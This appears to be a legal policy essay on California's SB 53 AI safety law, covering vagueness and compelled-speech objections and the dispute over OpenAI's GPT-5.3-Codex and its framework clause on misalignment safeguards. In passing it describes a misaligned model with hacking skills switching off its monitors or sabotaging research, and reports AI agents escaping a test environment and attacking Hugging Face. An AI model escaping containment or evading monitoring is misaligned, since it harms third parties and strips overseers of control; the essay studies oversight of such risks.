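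xAI has also sued over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and that case, xAI v. Bonta, is on appeal. It doesn't concern a framework law either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, wrote that xAI's speech arguments, if courts accepted them, would call into question both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law. The breadth of those consequences may make a court reluctant to go so far. Sokhansanj also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not sued and had posted the disclosures that AB 2013 requires.

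Free-speech organizations do not all side with xAI. In July 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in the training-data case, arguing that the public needs more transparency because a few large companies control information about how AI systems work (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). On this view, disclosure serves free expression by letting people judge the tools they increasingly use to get information.

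More moderate commentators think the objection depends on how a legislature drafts its law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advised legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It requires a company to describe how it "approaches" a risk, which leaves the company free to explain its own view. But the state defined catastrophic risk, and much of a framework is judgment about which dangers to test for and how much protection is enough.

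The US Justice Department's position differs from that of the objectors, though it is sometimes counted among them. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join xAI's case against Colorado. It argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination that favors diversity. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, also describes an equal protection case. The department did not adopt xAI's compelled-speech theory in that announcement, and its argument has little to do with catastrophic risk.

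The federal government does have a broader complaint about state AI laws. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January memo from the Attorney General, created a task force to litigate over them and quoted President Trump's warning that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". That complaint could apply to framework laws, but it concerns who should regulate. A single federal law copied from SB 53 would fully resolve it without addressing the speech objection. The president's executive order on state AI laws named only Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

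The trade associations, by contrast, did address a framework law. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote a joint letter about SB 53. The version reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contained no First Amendment argument. The associations objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They said that quarterly reports on internal use were unnecessary and that the state might fail to protect the reports from criminals or foreign governments. They also wanted companies to be able to omit confidential information without justifying each redaction.

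Some of these requests were reasonable. A period to correct mistakes would make sense for a company that posted its framework on the wrong web page, although it would do little to fix a safety test skipped before a launch. Tran reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chamber of Progress also lobbied against SB 53, warning of duplicate reporting and harm to innovation. The bill's main opponents complained about cost, confidentiality and penalties, while the fullest free-speech argument came from a company attacking other kinds of AI law.

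xAI did accuse Colorado's law of vagueness as well. It said the law left important terms poorly defined and allowed the Attorney General, who alone enforces it, to decide their meaning by making rules. California gives its Attorney General no such power under SB 53. New York's new office has a rulemaking power that looks somewhat more like Colorado's, though the office would be filling in a law built around the company's own document.

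### Safety advocates

In November 2025, as Congress considered a national approach to AI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a short paper arguing that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. The group called the law "a good first step for transparency" but argued that disclosure would not protect the public from a catastrophe if nothing required a company's promises to be adequate.

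The group wrote that nothing in SB 53 would stop a large company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That is probably a slight overstatement, since such a statement might not count as a framework at all. But a company could avoid that problem by describing a real procedure that accomplishes very little, such as an annual meeting at which managers discuss biological risk and decide whether to act.

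The group's most worrying example was a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market. SB 53 does not itself require the company to do anything about it. Suppose new tests show that a released model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen:

- If the framework promises to withdraw such a model, the company must withdraw it.
- If the framework says that the company "may consider" further safeguards, the company can leave the model available.
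- The test result alone is not a "critical safety incident", because that term mostly requires actual harm.
- The company need not publish a new transparency report unless it releases a new or substantially modified model.

The company could not lawfully tell the public that the model was safe, and an employee responsible for safety could report the danger to the Attorney General. Ordinary negligence law might also apply if someone got hurt. Still, SB 53 would mostly let the company decide whether to fix the model.

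The hedged wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' frameworks supports a moderate version of this worry. A framework can look substantial and still leave the company free to do as it likes when keeping its promise would be hardest.

Supporters would reply that having to publish a framework discourages companies from writing a weak one. Customers, journalists and rival developers can compare frameworks, and a company with an obviously weak one may find it harder to sell to a bank or a hospital. This probably deters extremely weak frameworks. It works less well when the weakness is technical, because few readers can tell a demanding biological test from an easy one, and hardly anyone can when the company has redacted the relevant threshold.

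Americans for Responsible Innovation also warned that a company could discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety. The group did not mention that SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification for a material change. But the Act doesn't require the justification to be a good one, and the company doesn't need anyone's permission.

On enforcement, the group wrote that the state would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, so it might catch only "fairly egregious cases". A September 2025 amendment to SB 53 strengthens this point. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, including outside auditors and the "red-teamers" who attack a model to find its weaknesses. These people might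 be among the first to learn that a company had skipped or weakened a test.

Some critics attribute such gaps to bargaining. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's list of concessions to the bill's opponents supports this account. The amendments weren't necessarily all bad, since some clarified definitions. But this history makes it harder to claim that SB 53's light requirements reflect only a considered judgment about the state of the science.

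Two of the group's other criticisms apply mainly to a federal version of the law. The group wanted a federal agency to be able to update the law's coverage, because Congress can take years to revise a statute while California passes hundreds of bills a year. That power is less pressing for a California law. The group also wanted federal experts to have emergency powers if a catastrophe seemed imminent, which a state could adopt too.

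As an alternative, the group pointed to the original text of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and banned unreasonably risky models. New York later dropped the ban, moving away from the minimum standard the group had requested. The group also asked for verification and mentioned bills in Illinois and Michigan that would require outside audits. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement.

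Most safety advocates saw some value in SB 53. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research were among its registered supporters. Newsom promoted the law as a blueprint, but Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

Supporters and safety advocates therefore disagree mainly about what happens after the first law passes. If legislators use the published frameworks to write firmer rules within a few years, a weak first law does limited harm and produces useful evidence. If the first law becomes permanent, or Congress copies it and blocks the states from going further, companies may keep writing their own standards indefinitely.

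Constitutional objectors would find some of those firmer rules easier to accept than others. A rule that developers must protect their model weights from theft governs conduct, so the argument about forced statements would hardly apply. A rule about what a model may tell its users would be harder for them to accept, because xAI claims that every choice it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act. The safety advocates' preferred remedy could therefore avoid one speech dispute but start another, and revive the question of whether words like "reasonable" are clear enough.

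### What each view predicts

Few people on any side have addressed all four of the questions below. Entries marked "inferred" extend the arguments they have made.

| | Supporters | Constitutional objectors | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarity** | Companies will understand duties that they wrote themselves | The state's own terms will still be open to dispute | Companies will choose loose wording, so there will be little to enforce (inferred) |
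| **Speech** | The law is fairly safe, because the state picks the topics and the company picks the answers | The law is at risk, because the state still forces a company to speak about contested predictions (inferred from attacks on other AI laws) | Rules about conduct would be safer than rules about disclosure (inferred) |
| **Revision** | Companies will update their frameworks as the science improves | Freedom to revise will not cure an order to speak (inferred) | Companies will drop promises that become inconvenient |
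| **Enforcement** | Publication, incident reports and whistleblowers will expose failures and inform later laws | The state may fine companies heavily for paperwork errors (trade associations) | The state will catch only the most obvious violations |

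## Does a company's own wording answer the vagueness objection?

Supporters' simplest legal argument for laws like SB 53 is that a company can hardly call a rule unclear if it wrote the rule itself. This is partly right. Courts strike down vague laws both because people can't tell what the laws forbid and because officials can enforce them however they like. Letting the company choose the words does much more to solve the first problem than the second.

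### What the doctrine protects against

The standard account of vagueness comes from Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972). Richard Grayned joined a demonstration outside a high school in Illinois, and the city prosecuted him under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, but explained what would make such a law void for vagueness. A law has to give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits. It also has to give explicit standards to the people who enforce it, since otherwise police officers, judges and juries make policy case by case and can easily discriminate. The Court wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language", and thought the school setting made it clear enough which noises counted.

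A law can tell people roughly what to do and still leave too much to the enforcer. In Kolender v. Lawson (1983), the Court struck down a California law that required people stopped for loitering to show police "credible and reliable" identification. Edward Lawson, whom police had stopped about fifteen times, knew he had to identify himself but not whether his identification would satisfy a particular officer, because the law let each officer decide. The Court said the more important part of the vagueness doctrine is the requirement that laws set minimal guidelines for enforcement.

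Courts are more forgiving when a law regulates business. In Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), a village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers sued before the village had enforced the rule against it. The Court upheld the ordinance and described what affects how clear a law must be:

- Businesses have to plan ahead, so a court can expect them to read the law, and they can often ask the regulator what it means.
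- A civil fine does less damage than a criminal conviction, so courts tolerate more imprecision.
- Vague wording is less unfair if the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing.
- A law that threatens free speech has to meet a stricter test.

Most of this favors California. Every company that the framework duty covers has more than $500 million in revenue and presumably good lawyers, and the penalty is only a fine. But SB 53 does not require the state to prove that a company knew it was violating its framework, and it creates no procedure for asking what a term means. New York's new office could at least answer such questions by making rules.

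The state could lose much of its advantage if a court decided that the duty to publish a framework burdens protected speech, because the court might then apply the stricter vagueness test. The vagueness question therefore depends partly on how courts resolve the compelled speech question. Courts have said little so far, and in xAI v. Bonta, the training-data case, the court found the record on vagueness undeveloped.

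### How vulnerable was "reasonable care"?

Critics of SB 1047 thought its duty of "reasonable care" was vague enough to raise a serious constitutional problem. The case law gives them limited support, so letting companies write the standard themselves may not solve a serious constitutional problem.

In Nash v. United States (1913), businessmen convicted under federal antitrust law argued that they could not have known which restraints on trade a jury would find unreasonable. The Court rejected the challenge even though the penalties were criminal. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people's fates often depend on correctly estimating some matter of degree. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law as vague, but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. SB 1047's "unreasonable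 risk" is a similar standard.

The critics' best old precedent is United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co. (1921). A wartime statute made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and prosecutors charged a St. Louis grocer over the price of sugar. The Court held the provision void because it set no standard for a reasonable price. Antitrust law had a long history of decisions about restraints of trade, but the grocer had no similar guidance and depended on the opinion of whichever jury tried him. AI safety in 2024 was arguably closer to the grocer's situation, because developers disagreed about which tests to run and what results were acceptable. Still, SB 1047 was a civil measure aimed at a few very large companies, and it required courts to compare a developer's practices with those of its peers.

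Data security is probably the closest modern comparison, since it also involves technical precautions against attacks that are hard to predict. In FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide (2015), hackers broke into a hotel company's systems three times. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sued under a statute that forbids "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention computers. Wyndham argued that it had no notice of what security the law required. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, reasoning that a company could compare the cost of better security with the harm it would probably prevent, and that Wyndham could hardly have been surprised after the second break-in.

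LabMD v. FTC (2018) helps the critics more. An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Georgia, had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file of personal information about some 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information, but the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to enforce the order.

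To explain the problem, the court imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying the order. The agency's expert would testify that a reasonable program includes some measure X and that LabMD had not adopted it. LabMD's expert would testify that a program can be reasonable without it. Since the order never mentioned X, the judge would have no way to decide between them. If the judge then added X to the order, the FTC could later ask for Y, and the judge would be managing the company's security one measure at a time. The court concluded that the order imposed "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

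Two AI safety experts could easily have the same argument. But the LabMD ruling concerned an order addressed to one company, which has to be more specific than a statute because disobeying it can lead directly to penalties or contempt of court. The ruling doesn't stop legislatures from requiring reasonable care, and the judges even assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's poor security had been unlawful.

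LabMD provides a good argument for company-written standards. If a developer's framework promises to run test X before every release, a judge knows what to check. But a company can also write its framework as loosely as the FTC wrote its order. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety document, requires highly capable models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the document, called this standard "super vague" and pointed out that it would fit any level of danger. Experts could argue about "sufficiently" for as long as they could about "reasonably", and the fact that OpenAI chose the word would not settle the argument.

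### What writing the rule does for a company

A company's authorship of its framework helps most in answering the objection that it lacked notice. A developer that is unsure what "adequate testing" means in its own framework can ask the employee who drafted the phrase, define it, or replace it with something more precise, such as a number. A company that did none of these would get little sympathy for saying that it lacked fair warning.

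However, a company knows only what it meant by its wording, and a court may read the words differently. A large company may not even have one clear intention. The people who drafted its framework may have left, disagreed with each other, or never considered the case that later came up. OpenAI dated its framework April 15, 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so its staff wrote it as company policy. But the company then had three months between the signing of SB 53 and its start date to fix anything unclear.

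Authorship does less to prevent arbitrary enforcement. If a sentence in a framework has two plausible readings, the Attorney General can sue on the stricter one or do nothing, and SB 53 offers no guidance about which to choose. The Attorney General also chooses which companies to sue. Suppose the state fines one developer for skipping a biological test but ignores a rival that skipped the same test. This would look like favoritism if both companies were held to a common standard, but under SB 53 the rival may never have promised the test, so real favoritism would be harder to spot.

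Separate frameworks also make it harder for the law to become clearer over time, because each has its own terms and thresholds and courts would have to interpret each one separately. When a court decides that a surgeon failed to take reasonable care, other surgeons learn something about their own duties. Google would learn much less from a ruling on the phrase "large-scale internal deployment" in OpenAI's framework, unless Google's framework used the same phrase.

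A company's authorship of its framework doesn't make the state's own wording any less vague. The California Legislature left "material modification" and "materially false or misleading" undefined, and a company can't fix this by drafting its framework carefully. It can describe what will cause it to update the framework, but it can't decide for the state which updates are material.

Courts have experience with the word "material". In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. A court could adapt this test to SB 53, so a vagueness challenge to the word is unpromising. The court would still have to decide whose judgment should replace the shareholder's. Suppose a company announces that its new model performed about as well as the previous one on a biological test. The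 average score barely changed, but the score on questions about spreading a pathogen through the air tripled. A specialist would find the announcement badly misleading, while an ordinary customer might not understand why.

"Material modification" is harder to interpret, because a framework's readers are not deciding whether to buy shares. If a developer replaces one biology test with another it considers equivalent, it may honestly believe that nothing material has changed. A rival scientist might think the new test is much easier. The developer then has to guess which view a court would take, although writing its own framework is supposed to spare it that guesswork.

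### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of these ideas came on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI published a safety report for a new coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws.

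OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one test, which requires breaking into simulated computer networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

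The dispute arose from one item in the framework's list of what should follow from a High rating in cybersecurity. The item begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", cites an appendix, and ends "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The concern is that a misaligned model with strong hacking skills, working inside the company, could switch off the systems that monitor it or sabotage research.

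OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report on internal deployment would require. The company therefore came close to conceding that it had not met the clause, if the clause applied.

OpenAI's position was that the clause did not apply. In a note near the end of the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model required the safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when such capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI added that it would make this more explicit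 in future versions.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The Midas Project argued that the model had crossed the High threshold and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards in place. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

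Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, rejected the claim of ambiguity. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it". He had read the documents and added, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance. A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy on indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this finding. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed.

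### Which reading fits the text?

The phrase "in conjunction with" was already in OpenAI's framework before February. It appears in the framework's table, next to the disputed clause, in a column that describes two risks from a High cybersecurity model. People could use the model for many more attacks and, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", it could get around OpenAI's own controls. The next column lists the safeguards.

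The best argument for OpenAI is that each safeguard addresses one of the dangers, so it has no use when that danger is absent. Safeguards against misuse address attacks by outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment address a model that evades control, a danger the framework describes as arising together with long-range autonomy. The heading of the safeguards column also uses the word "guidelines", which sounds less strict than "rules".

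The text offers more support for the other reading, that the cybersecurity clause applies regardless of autonomy. The disputed item begins with the word "Require". OpenAI included an explicit condition in it, "for large-scale internal deployment", but did not mention autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. If autonomy were an unstated condition of the cybersecurity clause, the two provisions would largely overlap.

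Another reading makes sense of both parts of the document. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the section on misalignment safeguards includes a "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI can use to show that a model is safe. Autonomy might therefore matter at a later stage. A High cybersecurity rating would oblige OpenAI to make a case that internal use was safe, and it could do so with evidence that the model could not act independently for long. On this reading, the clause applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI could have satisfied it without building much, but it would have had to make the case properly. A note explaining why no case was necessary would not be enough.

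The review is useful evidence because it dates from the framework's publication in April 2025, long before anyone had a reason to take sides. The reviewer read the clause much as the Midas Project later did, listing misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability, but added the word "probably". In a footnote, the reviewer called the result of a close reading "confusing" and said the role of long-range autonomy was unclear. The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, but Calvin's view that the text isn't ambiguous seems too strong, because a careful and fairly hostile reader noticed the uncertainty ten months before OpenAI did.

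Even OpenAI's reading would not have settled the dispute, because someone would still have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this and had relied on substitutes, such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The evidence in the system card is mixed. US government testers found that the model kept making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis, but it solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it.

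OpenAI's interpretation helps it less on vagueness than it first appears. If the duty depends on a capability that OpenAI cannot yet measure, OpenAI can't be sure when the duty begins, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove that it had begun. The company's own wording created this uncertainty, which a state-written rule might have avoided.

The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" is also unclear. The disputed clause covers use inside the company, so releasing the model to the public did not in itself trigger it. OpenAI might have had a defense if only a small team had been using the model, but neither the clause nor the column around it specifies how many users make a deployment large-scale.

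### How a court might settle it

Judges have no established body of law for interpreting a safety framework. It isn't a contract, since nobody agreed to it with the company, and it isn't a regulation, since no agency issued it. Judges would have to borrow rules from another area of law, and the main candidates lead to different results.

Contract law often resolves ambiguity against whoever drafted the document. California's Civil Code includes this rule, and courts apply it most readily to insurance policies, which customers cannot negotiate. The public can't negotiate a safety framework either, and OpenAI could have prevented the ambiguity by adding a few words to its table. But the Civil Code treats the rule as a last resort, for uncertainty that remains after a court has applied the other rules of interpretation. Courts also usually use the rule to decide which of two parties bears a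 loss, and a judge may be less willing to use it to impose a fine. Applying it strictly could also lead companies to write less in their frameworks, because the state could hold them to the harshest reading of every sentence.

A court could instead accept the drafter's account of what it meant. OpenAI's note invites this approach. In a partial parallel, federal courts sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous regulation. The Supreme Court narrowed that practice in Kisor v. Wilkie (2019). The regulation must be truly ambiguous, and the agency's interpretation must be reasonable and reflect its considered judgment, so an agency can't rely on a position it adopted for convenience in a lawsuit. Critics had long worried that such deference rewards agencies for writing vague rules and explaining them later.

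That worry is greater when the drafter is the company facing the fine. OpenAI explained its intention on the day it published the safety report for the first model to which the clause could apply. An explanation from April 2025 would be much more persuasive. The company may well have drafts, emails or training materials from that time, which might show that staff had always understood the clause to depend on autonomy, or the opposite. A lawsuit could uncover such documents, whereas the Midas Project and Calvin had only the published text.

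The third possibility is for courts to read unclear wording in the company's favor because the state wants to punish it. Courts traditionally do this in criminal cases because a defendant should not go to prison over an unclear statute. California's courts have been less willing to do it for civil fines. In People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court (1996), a case about faucets that released lead into drinking water, the California Supreme Court observed that the state's courts had generally applied the principle only to criminal statutes. SB 53 also tells courts to construe "this act" liberally to achieve its purposes, but it is unclear whether that instruction also covers a document that the statute makes binding.

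A judge would more likely ask first how a reasonable reader would understand the words, and turn to these other rules only if that failed. SB 53 supports this approach because it requires companies to publish their frameworks so that outsiders can learn what the companies do. A meaning that outsiders couldn't discover would defeat that purpose. A reasonable reader would probably interpret the GPT-5.3-Codex clause as the Midas Project does, though not with great confidence. The judge could then take that uncertainty into account when setting the fine.

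The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against an accusation of lying. The company's claim that it complied could violate SB 53 if the claim was materially false or misleading. But OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework's text, so the Act's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements might protect the claim even if a court found that the company had not complied.

The dispute also shows how an unclear framework can compound the vagueness of the state's undefined terms. If the clause always depended on autonomy, OpenAI was merely explaining it in the system card note. If it did not, OpenAI was announcing a weaker commitment, and the Attorney General could argue that this was a material modification. OpenAI would then have had 30 days, until March 7, to publish a modified framework with a justification. OpenAI could not know whether it had this duty without knowing how a court would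 read the company's table.

### What happened after February

No public penalty case over the clause appears to have followed. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, it commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

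- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control.

For each kind, OpenAI is to assign the model a risk tier from one to three, and each tier has its own safeguards.

This is much clearer than the clause about misalignment. It led to another accusation in September, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini found that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview or full release of GPT-5.6, or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the newer models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

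This time, the main uncertainty is what OpenAI did. If it never assigned the tiers, it probably failed to comply with its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have followed the framework but still left the results out of the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

OpenAI's explanation also leaves it unclear which document binds the company. OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new Frontier Governance Framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory ..." This could mean that the new document only describes practices found elsewhere and adds no promises, but then OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had published the protocols that SB 53 requires. If the new document does contain those protocols,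 the company has to follow them, including the part about risk tiers. The two documents could also make up the framework together, in which case the disputed clause from February might still be binding.

In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns events in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Its caption names California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

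Both of those laws are far more open-ended than anything in OpenAI's frameworks. The unfair competition law forbids business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". Under "unlawful", the state can bring in violations of other statutes, which could include SB 53, and "unfair" is a very general standard. A developer that follows its framework exactly therefore still faces broad duties that it did not write. SB 53 expressly preserves those duties by making its own obligations cumulative with those under other laws. The company-written standard gives developers a clearer rule to follow but doesn't protect them from the vague ones.

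The lawsuit could also raise the problem in LabMD again, because Bonta is asking for a court order as well as money. An order to monitor experimental models "adequately" would invite the same dispute between experts that troubled the Eleventh Circuit, although a California court doesn't have to follow that decision. An order to keep a particular kind of test environment disconnected from the internet would be easier to enforce. OpenAI's own policies might help the court choose specific terms.

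The suit also suggests that evidence about what a company meant by its framework could be hard to obtain. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas about the attacks with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. But if the Attorney General has difficulty getting records of a major hacking incident, old drafts of a policy document may also be hard to get.

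### Can a framework be too vague to comply?

SB 53 punishes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework so loose that the company could never violate it might not count as one, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols.

A protocol is ordinarily a procedure that someone can follow, so one possible test is whether a new employee could tell from the document alone what to do when a model scored badly on a safety evaluation. "We take biological risk seriously and will respond appropriately" would fail. "If the model scores above 60 percent, the safety committee must meet before release" would pass, even if 60 percent is a reckless threshold.

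The California Legislature also declared in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, because not every developer's voluntary reporting was consistent and sufficient. It would be odd if a document that nobody could check satisfied a law with that aim. But the section that sets out the duty requires a developer to state only how it "approaches" each subject, and even a vague approach fits that wording. Courts usually give more weight to a statute's operative words than to its findings.

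Almost every company would also fail a demanding test. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds depended on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and companies tended to promise that they would develop safeguards later. For example, in its most dangerous category, "Critical", OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified what the safeguards must achieve. A judge might hesitate to read SB 53 in a way that meant every large developer had been breaking the law since January.

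Companies could write more specific frameworks, though. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The Attorney General could use the clearest frameworks as examples of a real protocol. This would resemble SB 1047's comparison with peers, except that SB 53 does not require courts to make it.

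A company facing this charge could raise the vagueness objection. SB 53 does not specify how detailed a framework must be, and the phrase "compliant document" is the state's, so the objection could survive even though the company wrote everything else. Its chances would depend on how bad the document was. A company that published one page of slogans could not plausibly claim that it had no warning, but one that published forty pages of procedures with a few noncommittal verbs would have a fair point. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" helps the state slightly, and its rulemaking power could help more. California's Attorney General could reduce the unfairness by publishing guidance before suing anyone, and would be wise to sue first over clearly inadequate documents.

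## Is a required framework compelled speech?

Courts apply a stricter vagueness test to laws that burden protected speech, and SB 53 almost certainly burdens it to some extent. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that a government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products. The dispute is about how good a reason the state needs to require this.

### How closely a court looks

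Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law requires someone to talk about a particular subject. Few laws survive this test, under which the state must show a compelling interest and loses if it could have achieved its aim while forcing less speech.

Commercial speech gets less protection. Its core is speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, but courts have extended the category to labels, warnings and other information that helps people decide whether to buy something. Judges often apply intermediate scrutiny to it, using a test from Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission (1980). The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

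The test most favorable to the state comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission because an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding plain facts. Under the Zauderer test, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial state interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

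NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) made it easier for speakers to avoid that lenient test. California required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the centers' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

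Judges have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers about radiation from cell phones, reasoning that it did not force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. But the court later rejected a warning that the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are also more wary of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that only tell users how it works, which would make a law about catastrophic risk harder to defend in court.

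A frontier AI framework can mix material that these tests treat differently. Imagine one that contains these sentences:

- "We tested the model on 300 questions about viruses."
- "We will delay the release of any model that scores above 60 percent."
- "We consider the risk of a model escaping human control to be low."

The sentence about viruses is a statement of fact, the one about delay is a company policy, and the one about human control is a prediction that some experts would dispute. A court could let the state require some of these statements but not others.

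### Signing a statement that the state wrote

Suppose a law made an AI company's chief executive sign the sentence "This model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophe." SB 1047's compliance statements came close to this. The best precedent against such a duty is National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC (2015), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

In 2010 Congress passed a law meant to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) that profited from mining gold, tin and other metals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then issued a rule under that law requiring companies to investigate where such minerals in their products came from. If a company could not rule out a link to the armed groups, it had to state in a report and on its website that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

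Two of the three judges held that this requirement violated the First Amendment. They thought the phrase implied moral responsibility for a war, which a company might reject even if it could not trace its minerals. They also thought that letting a company add its own explanation did not fix the problem, since almost anyone the government forces to speak can add a disclaimer.

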